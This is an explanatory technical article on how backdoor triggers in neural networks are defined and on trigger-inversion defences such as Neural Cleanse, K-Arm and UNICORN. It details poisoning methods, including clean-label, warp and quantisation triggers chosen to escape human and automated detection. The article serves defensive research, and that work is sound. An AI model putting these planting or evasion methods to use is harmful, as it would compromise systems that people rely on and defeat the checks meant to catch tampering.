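# Formal definitions of backdoor triggers in neural networks and what trigger inversion needs from them

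## What backdoors, triggers and trigger inversion are

A backdoor, or trojan, in a neural network is hidden behaviour that someone has planted and that appears only when an input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. On all other inputs the network works normally. For example, a network that reads road signs might recognise them correctly but mistake a stop sign with a yellow sticker on it for a speed limit sign. A trigger can also be a faint overlay, a colour filter or a slight warp, and in language models it can be a phrase. Trigger inversion is the attempt to recover an unknown trigger from the trained network.

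Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which are functions that take a picture and return one label from a fixed list. The picture is an array of numbers, usually three per pixel (red, green and blue), each between 0 and 255. The network turns this array into a list of scores, one for each class, and the highest score decides the label. The scores depend on the weights, a very large set of adjustable numbers. During training, an algorithm goes through labelled examples and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the network's answers are from the correct labels. Because the network learns its rule for recognising a stop sign this way, and nobody can easily read that rule off the weights, a backdoor can go unnoticed.

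### How an attacker plants a backdoor

Training a large network can take weeks on many processors, so people often pay someone else to do it or download an existing network. The threat model in *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) covers both cases. The customer tests the delivered network on images kept out of training and accepts it if the accuracy is high enough. A malicious trainer can do anything that still lets the network pass this test, including adding doctored examples to the training data, changing the training settings or writing the weights by hand.

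Attackers usually plant a backdoor through data poisoning. They add the trigger to some training images and change those images' labels to the target label (the class that triggered inputs should receive), so the network learns to associate the two. In the digit-recognition experiments of Gu and colleagues, a single bright pixel in the corner worked as a trigger. Across all 90 combinations of true digit and target digit, error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network trained on clean data, and the backdoor failed on at most 0.09% of the marked images. For road signs, they used a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower as triggers, each about the size of a Post-it note, and the networks classified more than 90% of the marked stop signs as speed limits. They also stuck a real Post-it on a real stop sign, which the network classified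 as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

An attacker can succeed with much less control than this. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, assumed an attacker who knows neither the network nor the rest of the training data and can only add a few images. They pasted a pair of purple sunglasses onto 57 face images and added these to a training set of about 600,000 images. The resulting face-recognition system identified more than 90% of faces in those sunglasses as the target person. Other attacks leave the training data unchanged, so a defender who inspects it would find nothing. The survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, covers attacks that edit the weights of a published model and some that flip a single bit in the memory of a running one.

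Whatever the route, the attacker has two goals, which Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021) state formally in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*. Accuracy on clean images should stay close to that of an honest network, and the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs that the network assigns to the target label, should be high. Guo and colleagues compute ASR only over images whose true class is not the target class. This restriction matters because, in a task with ten equally common classes, a flawless clean network already assigns 10% of all images to the target class.

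### The kinds of image trigger

A trigger function F describes what the attacker does to an image: it turns a clean image x into the triggered version F(x). For a patch, such as the yellow square, it is

F(x) = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ t.

Here t is the pattern, an array holding the sticker's picture, and m is the mask, an array with 1 where the sticker goes and 0 elsewhere. The sign ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Pixels under the sticker therefore come from t and all the others from x. The size of a patch matters a good deal. In *SoK*, Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) trained some 11,000 backdoored networks and found that trigger size influenced the attack more than the share of training images poisoned.

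A blended overlay replaces the hard-edged mask with a uniform transparency α:

F(x) = (1 − α)x + αt.

Chen and colleagues laid a Hello Kitty picture or random noise faintly over the whole image. The success rate grows with the overlay's opacity, α, so the attacker can keep α low in the poisoned training images to avoid notice and raise it during the attack. A mask with values between 0 and 1 can describe the patch, the overlay and a half-transparent pair of sunglasses.

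Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, added a wave to the picture. Their attack is known as SIG, and its trigger function is

F(x) = x + v, with v(i, j) = Δ sin(2πnj/w),

where i is the row, j the column, w the width of the image, n the number of waves across it and Δ their strength. On traffic signs they used Δ = 20 and n = 6, which gives six soft vertical bands that shift no pixel by more than 20 levels out of 255. They also left the labels alone. The wave went only onto images that already belonged to the target class, so a person comparing pictures with labels would find no mistake. This is clean-label poisoning, and it costs the attacker something. Barni and colleagues had to corrupt 20 to 40% of the target class, and in their digit tests, which used a brightness ramp in place of the wave, the success rate at training strength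 ran from 23% to 91% depending on the digit and the share corrupted.

A colour-filter trigger applies a fixed image-processing operation c to the whole picture, so the trigger function is F(x) = c(x), with no separate pattern to add. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023) tested three Instagram filters (1977, Kelvin and Moon) in *UNICORN*, a paper on inverting many kinds of trigger. The filter is the same for every photograph, but its effect on a pixel depends on the pixel's original value.

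Warping moves the contents of the picture about. Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, write it as

F(x) = W(x, M),

where M is a warping field that gives, for each point of the new image, the place in the old image to take the colour from. They build M once and use it for every image. They lay a coarse grid of control points over the picture (4 by 4 in their experiments), draw a random offset for each point, and scale the offsets to a chosen strength. Smooth interpolation extends the offsets to all the pixels, and a last step trims any that would reach past the border. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the network classified 94.15% of clean images correctly, and the warp succeeded 99.55% of the time. The backdoor even survived a trip through a phone camera pointed at a screen, with 96% success.

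WaNet also showed that the trigger an attacker applies can differ from the trigger a network learns, which makes triggers harder to define. With ordinary poisoning, the network reached the same accuracy and success rate, but it had learned to respond to small pixel-level artefacts left by the warping rather than to the warp itself. Neural Cleanse, an inversion method that looks for small patches, found a pattern of scattered dots and flagged the model. Nguyen and Tran fixed this by adding training images with slightly different random warps and their correct labels, so that only the exact field M would work as the trigger.

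Colour quantisation reduces the number of shades. In the attack of Wang, Zhai and Ma (2022), in *BppAttack*, each colour value goes from 8 bits to 5 by default, that is, from 256 possible levels to 32:

F(x) = (255/31) × round(31x/255).

Reducing pixel values from 8 bits to 5 and scaling them back turns 100 into about 98.7 and moves no value by much more than 4. For a reduction from b bits to d, the maximum values 255 and 31 become 2^b − 1 and 2^d − 1. The attack then uses dithering, which passes each pixel's rounding error on to its neighbours, to hide the bands of flat colour that rounding can produce. Its success rate on CIFAR-10 was 99.91% with 5 bits, but dropped with 7 because the change was too slight for the network to pick up.

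Finally, an attacker can train a second network to make a new trigger for every image. The version of Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, keeps the mask and replaces the fixed pattern with the output of a generator g:

F(x) = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ g(x).

They require that different images get clearly different patterns, and that a pattern made for one image does nothing on another. Training includes a penalty for sameness, because without it the generator settles on one uniform trigger. On CIFAR-10, the attack worked on 99.32% of images carrying their own pattern. When images carried a pattern made for another image, the network still classified 88.16% of them correctly. *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack known as ISSBA, which takes its idea from steganography, the craft of hiding messages in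 pictures. An encoder E hides a short string s in an image x as faint noise, F(x) = E(x, s), and the noise differs between images even though the string stays the same.

Li and colleagues call an attack sample-specific if any two images contain different triggers. Applying this definition requires a way to identify which part of an altered image is the trigger. They count the blended overlay as one shared trigger because t is the same for every image, although the change to the pixels, α(t − x), varies with the image. By the same reasoning, a warp is one shared trigger because M is the same for every image, but it is a different trigger for each image if the trigger is defined as the change to the pixels. Much of the disagreement over definitions comes from different choices about what to hold fixed across images.

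### Hard to see and small in pixels

Attackers want triggers that people overlook, but the size of the change to the pixel values doesn't determine whether people notice it. Nguyen and Tran took 25 traffic-sign images and made a triggered copy of each. They explained to 40 people how the attack worked, then asked them which of the 50 images were genuine. Wang and colleagues later repeated the test with BppAttack included. Random guessing would give 50% wrong answers on average.

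| Trigger | Pixels it changes | Wrong answers, 2021 test | Wrong answers, 2022 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | only those under the patch | 7.4% | 5.0% |
| Blended overlay | nearly all | 5.7% | 4.7% |
| Sinusoid (SIG) | nearly all | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Warp (WaNet) | most | 28.0% | 30.9% |
| Colour quantisation (BppAttack) | nearly all | not tested | 49.4% |

The patch leaves almost the whole picture untouched, yet people spot it at once. The warp alters most of the picture, and a pixel beside a sharp edge can change colour completely when the edge shifts slightly, yet trained observers were far worse at spotting it. Nguyen and Tran attribute this to the warp adding no foreign content, since people are much better at noticing something that does not belong than a slight change of geometry. Pixel values are also a poor guide to the visibility of the sinusoid, whose changes are gentle everywhere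 but which almost everybody saw.

Wang and colleagues point out that neither Lp distance, which adds up the changes pixel by pixel, nor SSIM, which scores the structural similarity of two images, matches human vision well. A defender therefore has no reliable formula for finding "invisible" changes, and a search limited to changes in a few pixels will miss the warp.

### How trigger inversion works

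The defender in this setting has a trained network but no access to the training data. In the UNICORN experiments, Wang and colleagues give the defender the network and ten correctly labelled clean images per class. The defender does not know the target label, so they have to run the search once for each label.

A run starts with a guess at the label, y, and an arbitrary candidate for the trigger function F. The defender applies F to the clean images, feeds the results to the network and measures how far the answers are from y. Because a network is a long chain of differentiable arithmetic, it is possible to calculate how each adjustable number in F should move to bring the answers closer to y. The defender moves them all a little and repeats the process many times. In symbols, with f for the network and L for the loss, the task is to

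minimise L(f(F(x)), y) + λ · cost(F), averaged over the clean images x, with F chosen from an allowed set S.

The term weighted by λ keeps the change small. Without such a limit, the search would succeed on any network, including clean ones, because painting an aeroplane over every photograph would make the network answer "aeroplane". Nguyen and Tran saw something close to this when they ran Neural Cleanse on a clean network with "airplane" as the guessed label. The resulting pattern was shaped like an aeroplane and was big enough to overwrite the image.

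If a modest change makes the network assign nearly every image to one label, the defender has reason to think that the network has a backdoor and that this label is its target. The defender can also screen incoming images for the recovered trigger and use it as a starting point for removing the backdoor.

To test how well an inversion worked, Wang and colleagues add the inverted trigger (the one the search returned) to images the search never used, and measure how often the network assigns them the target label. They call this rate ASR-Inv, to distinguish it from the success rate of the injected trigger, the one the attacker used. A high ASR-Inv proves that the inverted trigger works, but that trigger may still differ from the injected one. Wang and colleagues note that backdoors are imprecise, so something similar to the injected trigger will often activate them too. In one of their tests,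 the inverted trigger even had a higher success rate than the injected one (99.92% against 98.92%), which is unsurprising because it was optimised for that purpose.

### What a definition of a trigger has to do

The definition of a trigger determines the allowed set S. If S contains only patches, the search will return a patch or nothing useful, however long it runs. Wang and colleagues attribute the narrow reach of earlier work to this restriction. They ran four older methods, all of which look for a mask and a pattern in the pixels, on backdoored networks of the same design. ASR-Inv was between 89% and 95% on a patch backdoor, but only between 49% and 60% on a colour quantisation backdoor. If the real trigger is a reduction in colour depth and the search finds a patch that works about half the time, whether that is a partial success or a miss depends on what one counts as a trigger.

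So what should count as a trigger? A useful definition has to pass three tests:

1. It includes every known kind of trigger, from stickers to hidden strings.
2. It excludes what is not a backdoor.
3. A defender can search over it, with the network, a few clean images and a realistic amount of computing.

The second test is hard because clean networks, meaning those nobody has tampered with, also have weaknesses. Adversarial examples are inputs with small, carefully computed changes that make even a clean network give the wrong answer. Nguyen and Tran remark that triggers that vary from image to image are hard to tell apart from adversarial examples. Some clean networks also have natural backdoors, where a single pattern that nobody planted sends many images to one class.

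The definition in *BadNets* shows how the tests conflict. It defines a trigger as any secret property of the input that the attacker chooses, expressed as a function P with P(x) = 1 when the property is present, such that the backdoored network answers differently from an honestly trained one on all those inputs. This covers every trigger described above, and even a property that some photographs have without any editing. In principle it also excludes weaknesses that an honestly trained network would share, but the defender has no such network to compare with. P could also be any yes-or-no property of an image, so the definition gives a search no starting point. The mask and pattern are much easier to search for. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels they consist of 4,096 numbers, one per pixel for the mask and three per pixel for the pattern, which a computer can optimise quickly. However,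 no single choice of these numbers will reproduce a warp on two different photographs.

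## The trigger as a fixed patch: mask and pattern

Most inversion methods for image classifiers rest on a definition from 2019. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, took the patch formula and made it general. A trigger, on their definition, is anything that turns an image x into

F(x) = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ t,

with one mask m and one pattern t for all inputs. The attacks they set out to detect used only 0s and 1s in the mask. Wang and colleagues allowed the values in between because a search that works by small adjustments needs a mask that can change gradually.

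Neural Cleanse also distinguishes a backdoor from an adversarial example by keeping m and t the same for all inputs. It describes an adversarial change as specific to one image and ineffective on others, whereas a trigger sends arbitrary images to the target label. Natural backdoors make this distinction less clear because they are also fixed patterns that work on many images. The defender therefore needs some further sign of tampering, and Neural Cleanse uses the trigger's size.

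### The search and the outlier test

Suppose a 16-pixel sticker sends every image to class A. Then the smallest change that does this covers at most 16 pixels, because the sticker itself is one such change. For a class without a backdoor, the change has to overcome the real differences between classes and should be much larger. The 16-pixel limit follows logically, but the large difference in size is an expectation about how networks behave and about attackers, who want their triggers to go unnoticed.

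The search runs once for each label, and its penalty for large changes is λ · |m|, where |m| is the sum of the mask's entries. A pixel that the pattern replaces completely adds 1 to this sum, and one that it replaces by a tenth adds 0.1. Wang and colleagues adjust λ during the search so that more than 99% of the clean images are classified as y with the trigger applied. This gives one mask size per label, and the remaining step is to check whether any of them is abnormally small.

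To answer it they use the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that a few extreme values can hardly influence. Take a network with ten labels, numbered 0 to 9, and these invented mask sizes:

62, 71, 58, 66, 14, 75, 69, 60, 64, 73.

1. The median is 65.
2. The distances from 65 are 3, 6, 7, 1, 51, 10, 4, 5, 1 and 8.
3. The median of those distances, 5.5, is the median absolute deviation.
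4. Multiplying by 1.4826 gives 8.15. This constant makes the figure comparable to a standard deviation when the data follow a bell curve.
5. Dividing each distance by 8.15 gives the anomaly index. Label 4 scores 51/8.15 = 6.3, and no other label scores above 1.3.

A label counts as infected if its index is above 2 and its mask is relatively small, so the defender flags label 4. An ordinary standard deviation would be 16.6 here, inflated by the value 14 itself.

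The test can miss a backdoor that needs a larger mask. If label 4 in this example had needed a mask of 50, its index would have been 1.8 and the network would have passed. The test also assumes that most labels are clean. If the attacker had planted five backdoors, with masks of 12, 14, 15, 16 and 18 alongside the five largest masks above, the median would drop to 42, the scaled spread would rise to 40.8, and the smallest mask would score only 0.7. In Wang and colleagues' traffic-sign experiments, detection became very difficult once more than 8 of the 43 labels had backdoors, although the search still recovered the correct trigger for every infected label.

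### What Neural Cleanse found in 2019

The original tests covered six backdoored networks. Four (for digits, traffic signs and two sets of faces) had learned through data poisoning to respond to a white square covering roughly 1% of the image. The other two were face-recognition networks from the earlier Trojan Attack, in which triggers are designed to excite chosen neurons. Their triggers, a square and a watermark, covered 7% of the image. All six networks had an anomaly index above 3, while their clean counterparts all stayed below 2.

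The method wrongly flagged 23 clean labels in the backdoored network for 1,283 faces and one in a Trojan Attack network. False flags are not very surprising with so many classes, because about 2.3% of values in a bell curve fall far enough below the middle to be flagged, which would be 29 of 1,283 labels. However, the clean version of the 1,283-face network produced none.

The inverted triggers all worked on more than 97.5% of images, but they resembled the injected ones to very different degrees.

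| Network | Mask size of injected trigger | Mask size of inverted trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 16 | 12.0 |
| Traffic signs | 16 | 14.7 |
| Faces, 1,283 people | 25 | 22.8 |
| Faces, 65 people | 576 | 171.1 |
| Trojan Attack, square | 3,481 | 311.2 |
| Trojan Attack, watermark | 3,598 | 574.2 |

In the four poisoned networks, the inverted trigger appeared in the same corner as the original and looked roughly like it. In the two Trojan Attack networks, it appeared elsewhere in the image and looked different. Wang and colleagues suggest that tuning particular neurons also affected others, so that a wider range of patterns could activate the backdoor, and that the search found the smallest of these patterns.

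This matters for repair. Switching off the 30% of neurons that responded most to the inverted trigger in the network with the square cut the inverted trigger's success to 10.1%, but the real square still worked 87.3% of the time. Retraining the network on correctly labeled images that carried the inverted trigger cut the square's success to 3.7%, but retraining on clean images alone had already cut it to 10.9%, so the inverted trigger accounts for only part of the drop. The inverted trigger helped more in the four poisoned networks, where it looked like the real one. Retraining those networks on clean images alone left the attack's success above 93%, and adding the inverted trigger brought it down to 6.7% or less.

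### Why a warp does not fit

Take the simplest possible warp, which shifts a row of pixels left by one, so that each pixel takes the value of its right-hand neighbour. In one image, pixel 1 has the value 10 and its neighbour has 20, so pixel 1 goes from 10 to 20. In another image, pixel 1 has the value 50 and its neighbour has 10, so it goes from 50 to 10. If a single m and t describe this trigger, then at pixel 1

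(1 − m) · 10 + m · t = 20
(1 − m) · 50 + m · t = 10.

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives (1 − m) · 40 = −10, so m = 1.25 (and t = 18). A mask value must lie between 0, which leaves the pixel unchanged, and 1, which replaces it entirely, so no permitted mask and pattern produce both changes.

Widening the range wouldn't help, because the formula uses only the pixel's own value, while a warp depends on the values next to it. If a third image has 10 at pixel 1 and 200 beside it, the shift gives 200, but the formula with m = 1.25 and t = 18 gives 20 again. Warps that move things by less than a pixel have the same problem. If the new value is 70% of the old one and 30% of the neighbour's, it looks like a mask of 0.3, but the "pattern" is the neighbour's value, which changes from one photograph to the next.

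A way to see what the formula can express is to fix one pixel and plot its new value against its old one. With m and t fixed, the plot is a straight line whose slope, 1 − m, lies between 0 and 1. This settles the other triggers too:

- A colour filter fits if it fades every colour towards a fixed one. A filter that increases contrast needs a slope above 1, which would take a negative mask.
- The sinusoid adds a fixed amount to each pixel, and the formula can only approximate this. To add 20 levels, one can set m to 0.08 and t to 255, which adds 20 to a black pixel, 10 to a mid-grey one and nothing to a white one.
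- Colour quantisation produces a staircase that hugs the line F(x) = x. The closest simple fit is a mask of 0, that is, no trigger at all.
- A generated patch that differs between images can have a fixed mask, but it has no fixed pattern.

Later sections cover measurements of how often a search still finds a patch or overlay that sets off one of these backdoors.

### Small is a separate assumption

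The formula allows a trigger of any size, including a mask of 1s everywhere. The penalty λ · |m| and the outlier test both favor small masks, so a large trigger can fit the definition and still go undetected.

A large patch can make the infected label's mask hard to tell apart from those of clean labels. Wang and colleagues enlarged the white square on 32-by-32 traffic-sign images from 4 by 4 pixels to 16 by 16. Beyond 14 by 14, or 196 pixels, they could no longer distinguish the infected label's mask from the others. The limit depends on how large a mask is needed to push images into a clean class, which tends to grow with the number of classes. It was 18% of the image for a digit dataset with ten classes and 39% for a face dataset with 1,283.

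A blended overlay also fits the formula exactly, but its mask can be large even when the overlay is faint. With α = 0.2 on a 32-by-32 image, the mask size is 0.2 × 1,024 = 204.8, compared with 196 for the 14-by-14 square. Wang and colleagues defend their assumption by arguing that larger triggers are generally easier for people to see. This is true of white squares, but they acknowledge that attackers might find larger triggers that are less obvious.

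A small pattern can also cause a false positive. *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes a clean network for traffic-like signs in which two classes looked much alike. Adding a small pattern resembling the symbol at the centre of one sign made the network classify the other sign as that one. Neural Cleanse reported a backdoor, although the pattern was a natural feature of the class.

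### Better searches over the same set

Several groups kept the definition and worked on the search, which was slow. Scanning the network for 1,283 faces took 5.2 hours, and the full search could take up to 17 days on the most complex networks. Label-specific backdoors take even longer to find, because they work only on images from one victim class and the defender has to try every ordered pair of classes. ImageNet, a large standard collection of photographs, has 1,000 classes and therefore 999,000 pairs. Wang and colleagues saved time by running every label briefly and finishing only those with the smallest masks, but the true target's mask may not be among the smallest at that stage.

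K-Arm, the method of Shen and colleagues, treats each label or pair of labels as one arm of a multi-armed bandit. Every arm first gets two short rounds of optimization. After that, the scheduler usually picks the arm whose mask is small or has been shrinking fastest, but 30% of the time it picks one at random, so that arms that progress slowly at first get another chance. A preliminary screening also removes labels that rarely score high on clean images, since poisoning tends to raise the target label's score on images in general. On ImageNet, this screening cut the candidates from 1,000 to 20. In a test on seven backdoored and seven clean ImageNet networks, K-Arm classified all 14 correctly in 224 seconds each, while Neural Cleanse got 71% right and took about 61 hours per network.

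K-Arm uses a symmetry check to distinguish planted backdoors from natural features. If classes A and B merely look alike, one small pattern should turn A into B and another should turn B into A. A planted backdoor usually works in only one direction. Adding this check raised accuracy by 9 to 14 percentage points on networks from a US government competition.

None of this widens the definition. Shen and colleagues explicitly leave large triggers and colour filters out of scope. They did detect networks with generated patches that vary from image to image, but they used the screening scores to do so and did not expect the mask for the target label to stand out.

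TABOR, another method from 2019, adds techniques from explainable AI to the same kind of search. In the comparison by Shen and colleagues, it was more accurate than Neural Cleanse on the simplest set of networks (80% against 72%) but took nearly twice as long. On harder sets, it raised many false alarms.

*Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (Tao, Shen and colleagues, 2022) traces much of the trouble to the mask itself. Because the formula multiplies m by t, the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other. Where the mask is 0.05, changing the pattern by 20 levels changes the image by only one, so the search gets little information about which colour would help. Whether a larger mask would help depends on whether the colour is already a good one. The search therefore tends to get stuck at settings that no small adjustment improves, although much better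 ones exist.

They illustrate this by searching a clean CIFAR-10 network for a natural backdoor that makes it classify aeroplanes as dogs. Neural Cleanse changed 725 of the 1,024 pixels, most of them slightly, and succeeded on 66% of aeroplanes. Their own method changed 39 pixels and succeeded on 83%.

The method of Tao and colleagues drops the mask and searches over amounts to add and subtract:

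F(x) = clip(x + p − n),

where p and n are the increases and decreases for each pixel, and clip cuts the result to the range from 0 to 255. Each increase has the form 255 · ½(tanh(b) + 1), where b is the number that the search adjusts, and each decrease has the same form with its own b. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that flattens out at both ends. One end stands for no change and the other for the largest possible change, so the search tends to settle at one or the other and doesn't leave hundreds of slight changes behind. With a single curve running from full decrease to full increase, "no change" would sit on the steepest part, where a search is unlikely to come to rest. That is why each pixel gets two curves. The penalty adds up the changes over all pixels.

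This changes the definition as well as the search. The trigger now adds the same amount to a given pixel in every image, where before it pasted in the same colour. For strong changes the two forms give the same result, because adding 255 and clipping gives 255 whatever the original value. The new form still cannot represent a warp, because the additions required in the pixel-shift example differ (+10 and −40).

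Even so, Tao and colleagues flagged networks with warp backdoors. On four networks that carried the WaNet backdoor, their anomaly index was 3.15 for digits, 2.25 for CIFAR-10, 2.59 for traffic signs and 3.04 for faces, whereas Neural Cleanse stayed below the threshold of 2 on all of them. They attribute this to low-level features, such as curly lines, that the networks picked up during poisoning and that a small pattern could set off. Four networks are a small sample, and the CIFAR-10 result only just clears the threshold. Still, the results show that a defender can detect a backdoor and learn its target label with a definition that excludes the actual trigger, although the defender recovers an alternative trigger and not the warp.

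Even when the trigger is a fixed patch, a better search doesn't always succeed. When Shen and colleagues tracked K-Arm on samples of backdoored networks, the true target ended up with the smallest mask only about 90% of the time. Research in 2024 showed that inversion can fail even on triggers that fit the definition.

### Mask and pattern on image-text models

The case for keeping the old definition is that searches built on it still work on networks and triggers it was not designed for. *InverTune* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies the definition to CLIP, an OpenAI model that places images and texts in a shared space, so that a picture of a mushroom lands near the words "a photo of a mushroom". Any phrase can serve as a label, so the defender cannot try them all.

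InverTune first looks for a single adversarial change that makes the model misclassify images in general, and records which of the 1,000 ImageNet classes gains the most predictions. In a backdoored model, the errors tend to concentrate on the target class. InverTune then searches for the mask m and pattern t in the usual formula, favouring closeness to the target text and penalising a large mask, visible damage to the image and too large a shift in the model's representation of it. Finally, it retrains the neurons that respond most to the inverted trigger.

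Sun and colleagues write that a mask and a pattern can reconstruct "complex, spatially distributed triggers and even global transformations". They tested six attacks, three that use patches (BadNets, BadEncoder and BadCLIP) and three that alter the whole image. The table gives attack success rates on ImageNet.

| Attack | Injected trigger | Inverted trigger | Inverted trigger, tenfold mask penalty | Injected trigger after repair |
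|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 87.7% | 83.7% | 43.3% | 0.02% |
| BadEncoder | 80.1% | 75.6% | 62.5% | 1.02% |
| BadCLIP | 98.4% | 89.7% | 20.8% | 0.49% |
| Blended overlay | 96.4% | 90.2% | 10.0% | 0.14% |
| Sinusoid (SIG) | 82.6% | 76.4% | 0.05% | 0.28% |
| Warp (WaNet) | 96.2% | 90.8% | 20.0% | 0.09% |

The most important result is in the warp row, where the inverted trigger worked on 90.8% of images, nearly as often as the warp itself, and the repair removed almost all of the backdoor. But by the arithmetic above, the inverted trigger cannot be the warp. Sun and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that their inverted trigger is meant to activate the backdoor's pathways and need not replicate the physical trigger. Their claim about global transformations therefore holds only if "reconstruct" means finding a pattern with a similar effect, rather than recovering the transformation the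 attacker used.

The fourth column shows how much the results depend on the size assumption. Making the penalty on the mask ten times heavier cut the inverted triggers' success rates to 20% or below for all three whole-image attacks. InverTune copes with such triggers partly because it lets the mask grow, but a large enough mask can push a clean model to any label as well. The table lists only backdoored models, so it doesn't show how much of the 90.8% is due to the backdoor. Another experiment suggests that a good part is. The warp still worked 25.7% of the time after retraining with the adversarial change from the first step, compared with 0.09% after retraining with the inverted trigger.

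Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) reran InverTune on two versions of CLIP in *GARD*, which proposes a rival defence. After InverTune was applied, the overlay attack succeeded at most 2% of the time and the sinusoid attack less than 10%. BadVision, whose trigger is faint noise spread over the whole image and optimised for the attack, still succeeded 55.7% of the time on one version and 33.5% on the other.

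Wang, Cai and colleagues built two backdoored models that had the same target label, "banana", and differed only in their trigger. With a local patch, InverTune identified the target correctly. With noise over the whole image, it misidentified the target as "screen", and the repair lowered the attack's success rate only from 93.8% to 72.6%. When the researchers supplied the correct label and changed nothing else, the rate fell to 3.45%. The mask and pattern could therefore handle this global trigger, and the failure came from the earlier step, in which InverTune uses a local patch to search for the target label.

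## The trigger as an edit in a transformed input space

A fixed mask and pattern in the pixels cannot express a warp. In *UNICORN*, Wang and colleagues keep the mask and pattern but apply them to a different representation of the image. A function φ converts the image into that representation, the mixing happens there, and an inverse function φ⁻¹ converts the result back into pixels:

F(x) = φ⁻¹((1 − m) ⊙ φ(x) + m ⊙ t), with φ⁻¹(φ(x)) = x.

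As before, m and t are the same for every image, and so are the two functions. The condition on the right means that converting an image and converting it back, with no edit in between, returns the original.

For example, φ can represent an image by its frequencies. Every image is a sum of waves of different widths, directions and strengths. The list φ(x) contains their strengths, and φ⁻¹ adds the waves back together. Overwriting one entry in the list with a fixed value is as small an edit as a one-pixel sticker, but it changes pixels all over the image. The change depends on the wave's original strength, so it varies from image to image, and no mask and pattern in pixel space could describe it. If φ leaves the image unchanged, the formula is the one from Neural Cleanse.

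### Which attacks fit

Wang and colleagues sort eight attacks into four spaces, according to where they take the attacker's edit to happen:

- **Pixel space:** the patch, the blended overlay and the sinusoid (SIG).
- **Signal space:** the three Instagram filters.
- **Feature space:** the warp (WaNet). The name is confusing, because "feature space" usually means the activations inside the network, whereas this is a representation of the input.
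- **Numerical space:** colour quantisation (BppAttack).

The paper gives φ explicitly only for pixel space, where φ(x) = x, so it is worth trying to construct one for each of the other three spaces.

Quantisation fits this form very well. Let φ split each colour value into the nearest of the 32 permitted levels and a remainder, so that 100 becomes a level of 98.7 and a remainder of 1.3. A mask of 1 over all the remainders, with a pattern of 0, sets them to zero and leaves the levels unchanged. Adding the two parts then gives 98.7, as the attack requires.

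An edit in the transformed space can represent colour filters even when they increase contrast, which the old formula could not do. Suppose a filter moves every value 20% further from mid-grey, and φ stores which side of mid-grey each value is on and the reciprocal of its distance from mid-grey. The filter multiplies the distance by 1.2, so it multiplies the reciprocal by about 0.83, which is equivalent to applying a mask of about 0.17 with a pattern of 0 to the reciprocal.

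For the warp, φ needs extra coordinates. In the WaNet code, Nguyen and Tran add the warping field M to a grid that leaves every pixel in place, so a field of zeros returns the image unchanged. φ(x) can therefore be the image together with a field of zeros, and φ⁻¹ can warp the image by the field it is given. The trigger then has a mask equal to 1 over the field, and M as its pattern.

The sinusoid is the only attack that Wang and colleagues assign to the wrong space. The wave that Barni and colleagues use adds the same amount to a given pixel whatever its value, so the pixel's new value is a straight-line function of its old value with a slope of 1. In pixel space, the formula gives that slope only when the mask is 0, which leaves the image unchanged, so the formula can only approximate the wave.

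The sinusoid does fit exactly in another space. In a column where the wave adds 20 levels, let φ(x) = e^(−x/100). Adding 20 to x multiplies φ(x) by e^(−0.2), or about 0.82, which is equivalent to a mask of 0.18 with a pattern of 0. For example, a pixel of 100 becomes 0.368, the mask reduces this to 0.301, and converting back gives 120. In columns where the wave darkens the picture, φ(x) = e^(x/100) works the same way. This ignores the clipping of values above 255 or below 0. So the general definition covers the sinusoid, but the label "pixel space" is wrong if it means that φ changes nothing.

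The slip matters little in practice. The four older pixel-space methods that Wang and colleagues tested on the sinusoid found triggers that worked on 87% to 91% of images, so an approximation was good enough. But the slip does show that the four spaces are an informal grouping, with no rule for assigning a trigger to one of them.

### The search for φ

The defender does not know which space the attacker used, so they have to search for φ as well as m and t. Wang and colleagues replace φ with a neural network P and φ⁻¹ with a neural network Q. Both are U-Nets, a common design for turning one image into another. A U-Net condenses the image into a coarse summary and then expands it again, with side connections that carry fine detail from the first stage to the second.

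For each guessed label y, the search adjusts the weights of P and Q, the mask and the pattern all at once. It minimises the same loss as before, L(f(F(x)), y), where

F(x) = Q((1 − m) ⊙ P(x) + m ⊙ t).

Four limits apply by default:

1. **Reconstruction.** Q(P(x)) must be within 0.01 of x.
2. **Mask size.** The mask may cover at most 10% of the transformed space.
3. **Visual similarity.** The SSIM score between x and F(x) must exceed 0.85, where identical images score 1.
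4. **Disentanglement.** The activations that the trigger causes must decide the network's answer, whatever the rest of the image contains.

Each limit is a penalty term in the loss, with a large weight while the candidate violates the limit and zero weight once it complies. The loss therefore does not reward shrinking a mask further once it meets its limit, whereas Neural Cleanse looks for the smallest mask that works.

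Disentanglement is the new idea. To test it, the search cuts the suspect network in two at its last convolutional layer, a point at which the network has already reduced the picture to fairly abstract features. It puts a candidate trigger on a photograph, say of a cat, and keeps about a tenth of the resulting activations, which a second mask m′ selects. It fills in all the others from a different photograph without the trigger, say of a truck, and passes the mixture to the rest of the network. In symbols, with h for the first part of the network and g for the second, the search minimises

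L(g(A_c, A_b), y) + |m′|, where A_c = m′ ⊙ h(F(x)) and A_b = (1 − m′) ⊙ h(x′).

The image x′ is a random clean image other than x. Wang and colleagues call A_c the compromised activations and A_b the benign ones. The candidate complies when the first term is below 0.5. If L is the usual cross-entropy loss, the network then gives the label y a probability above about 61%.

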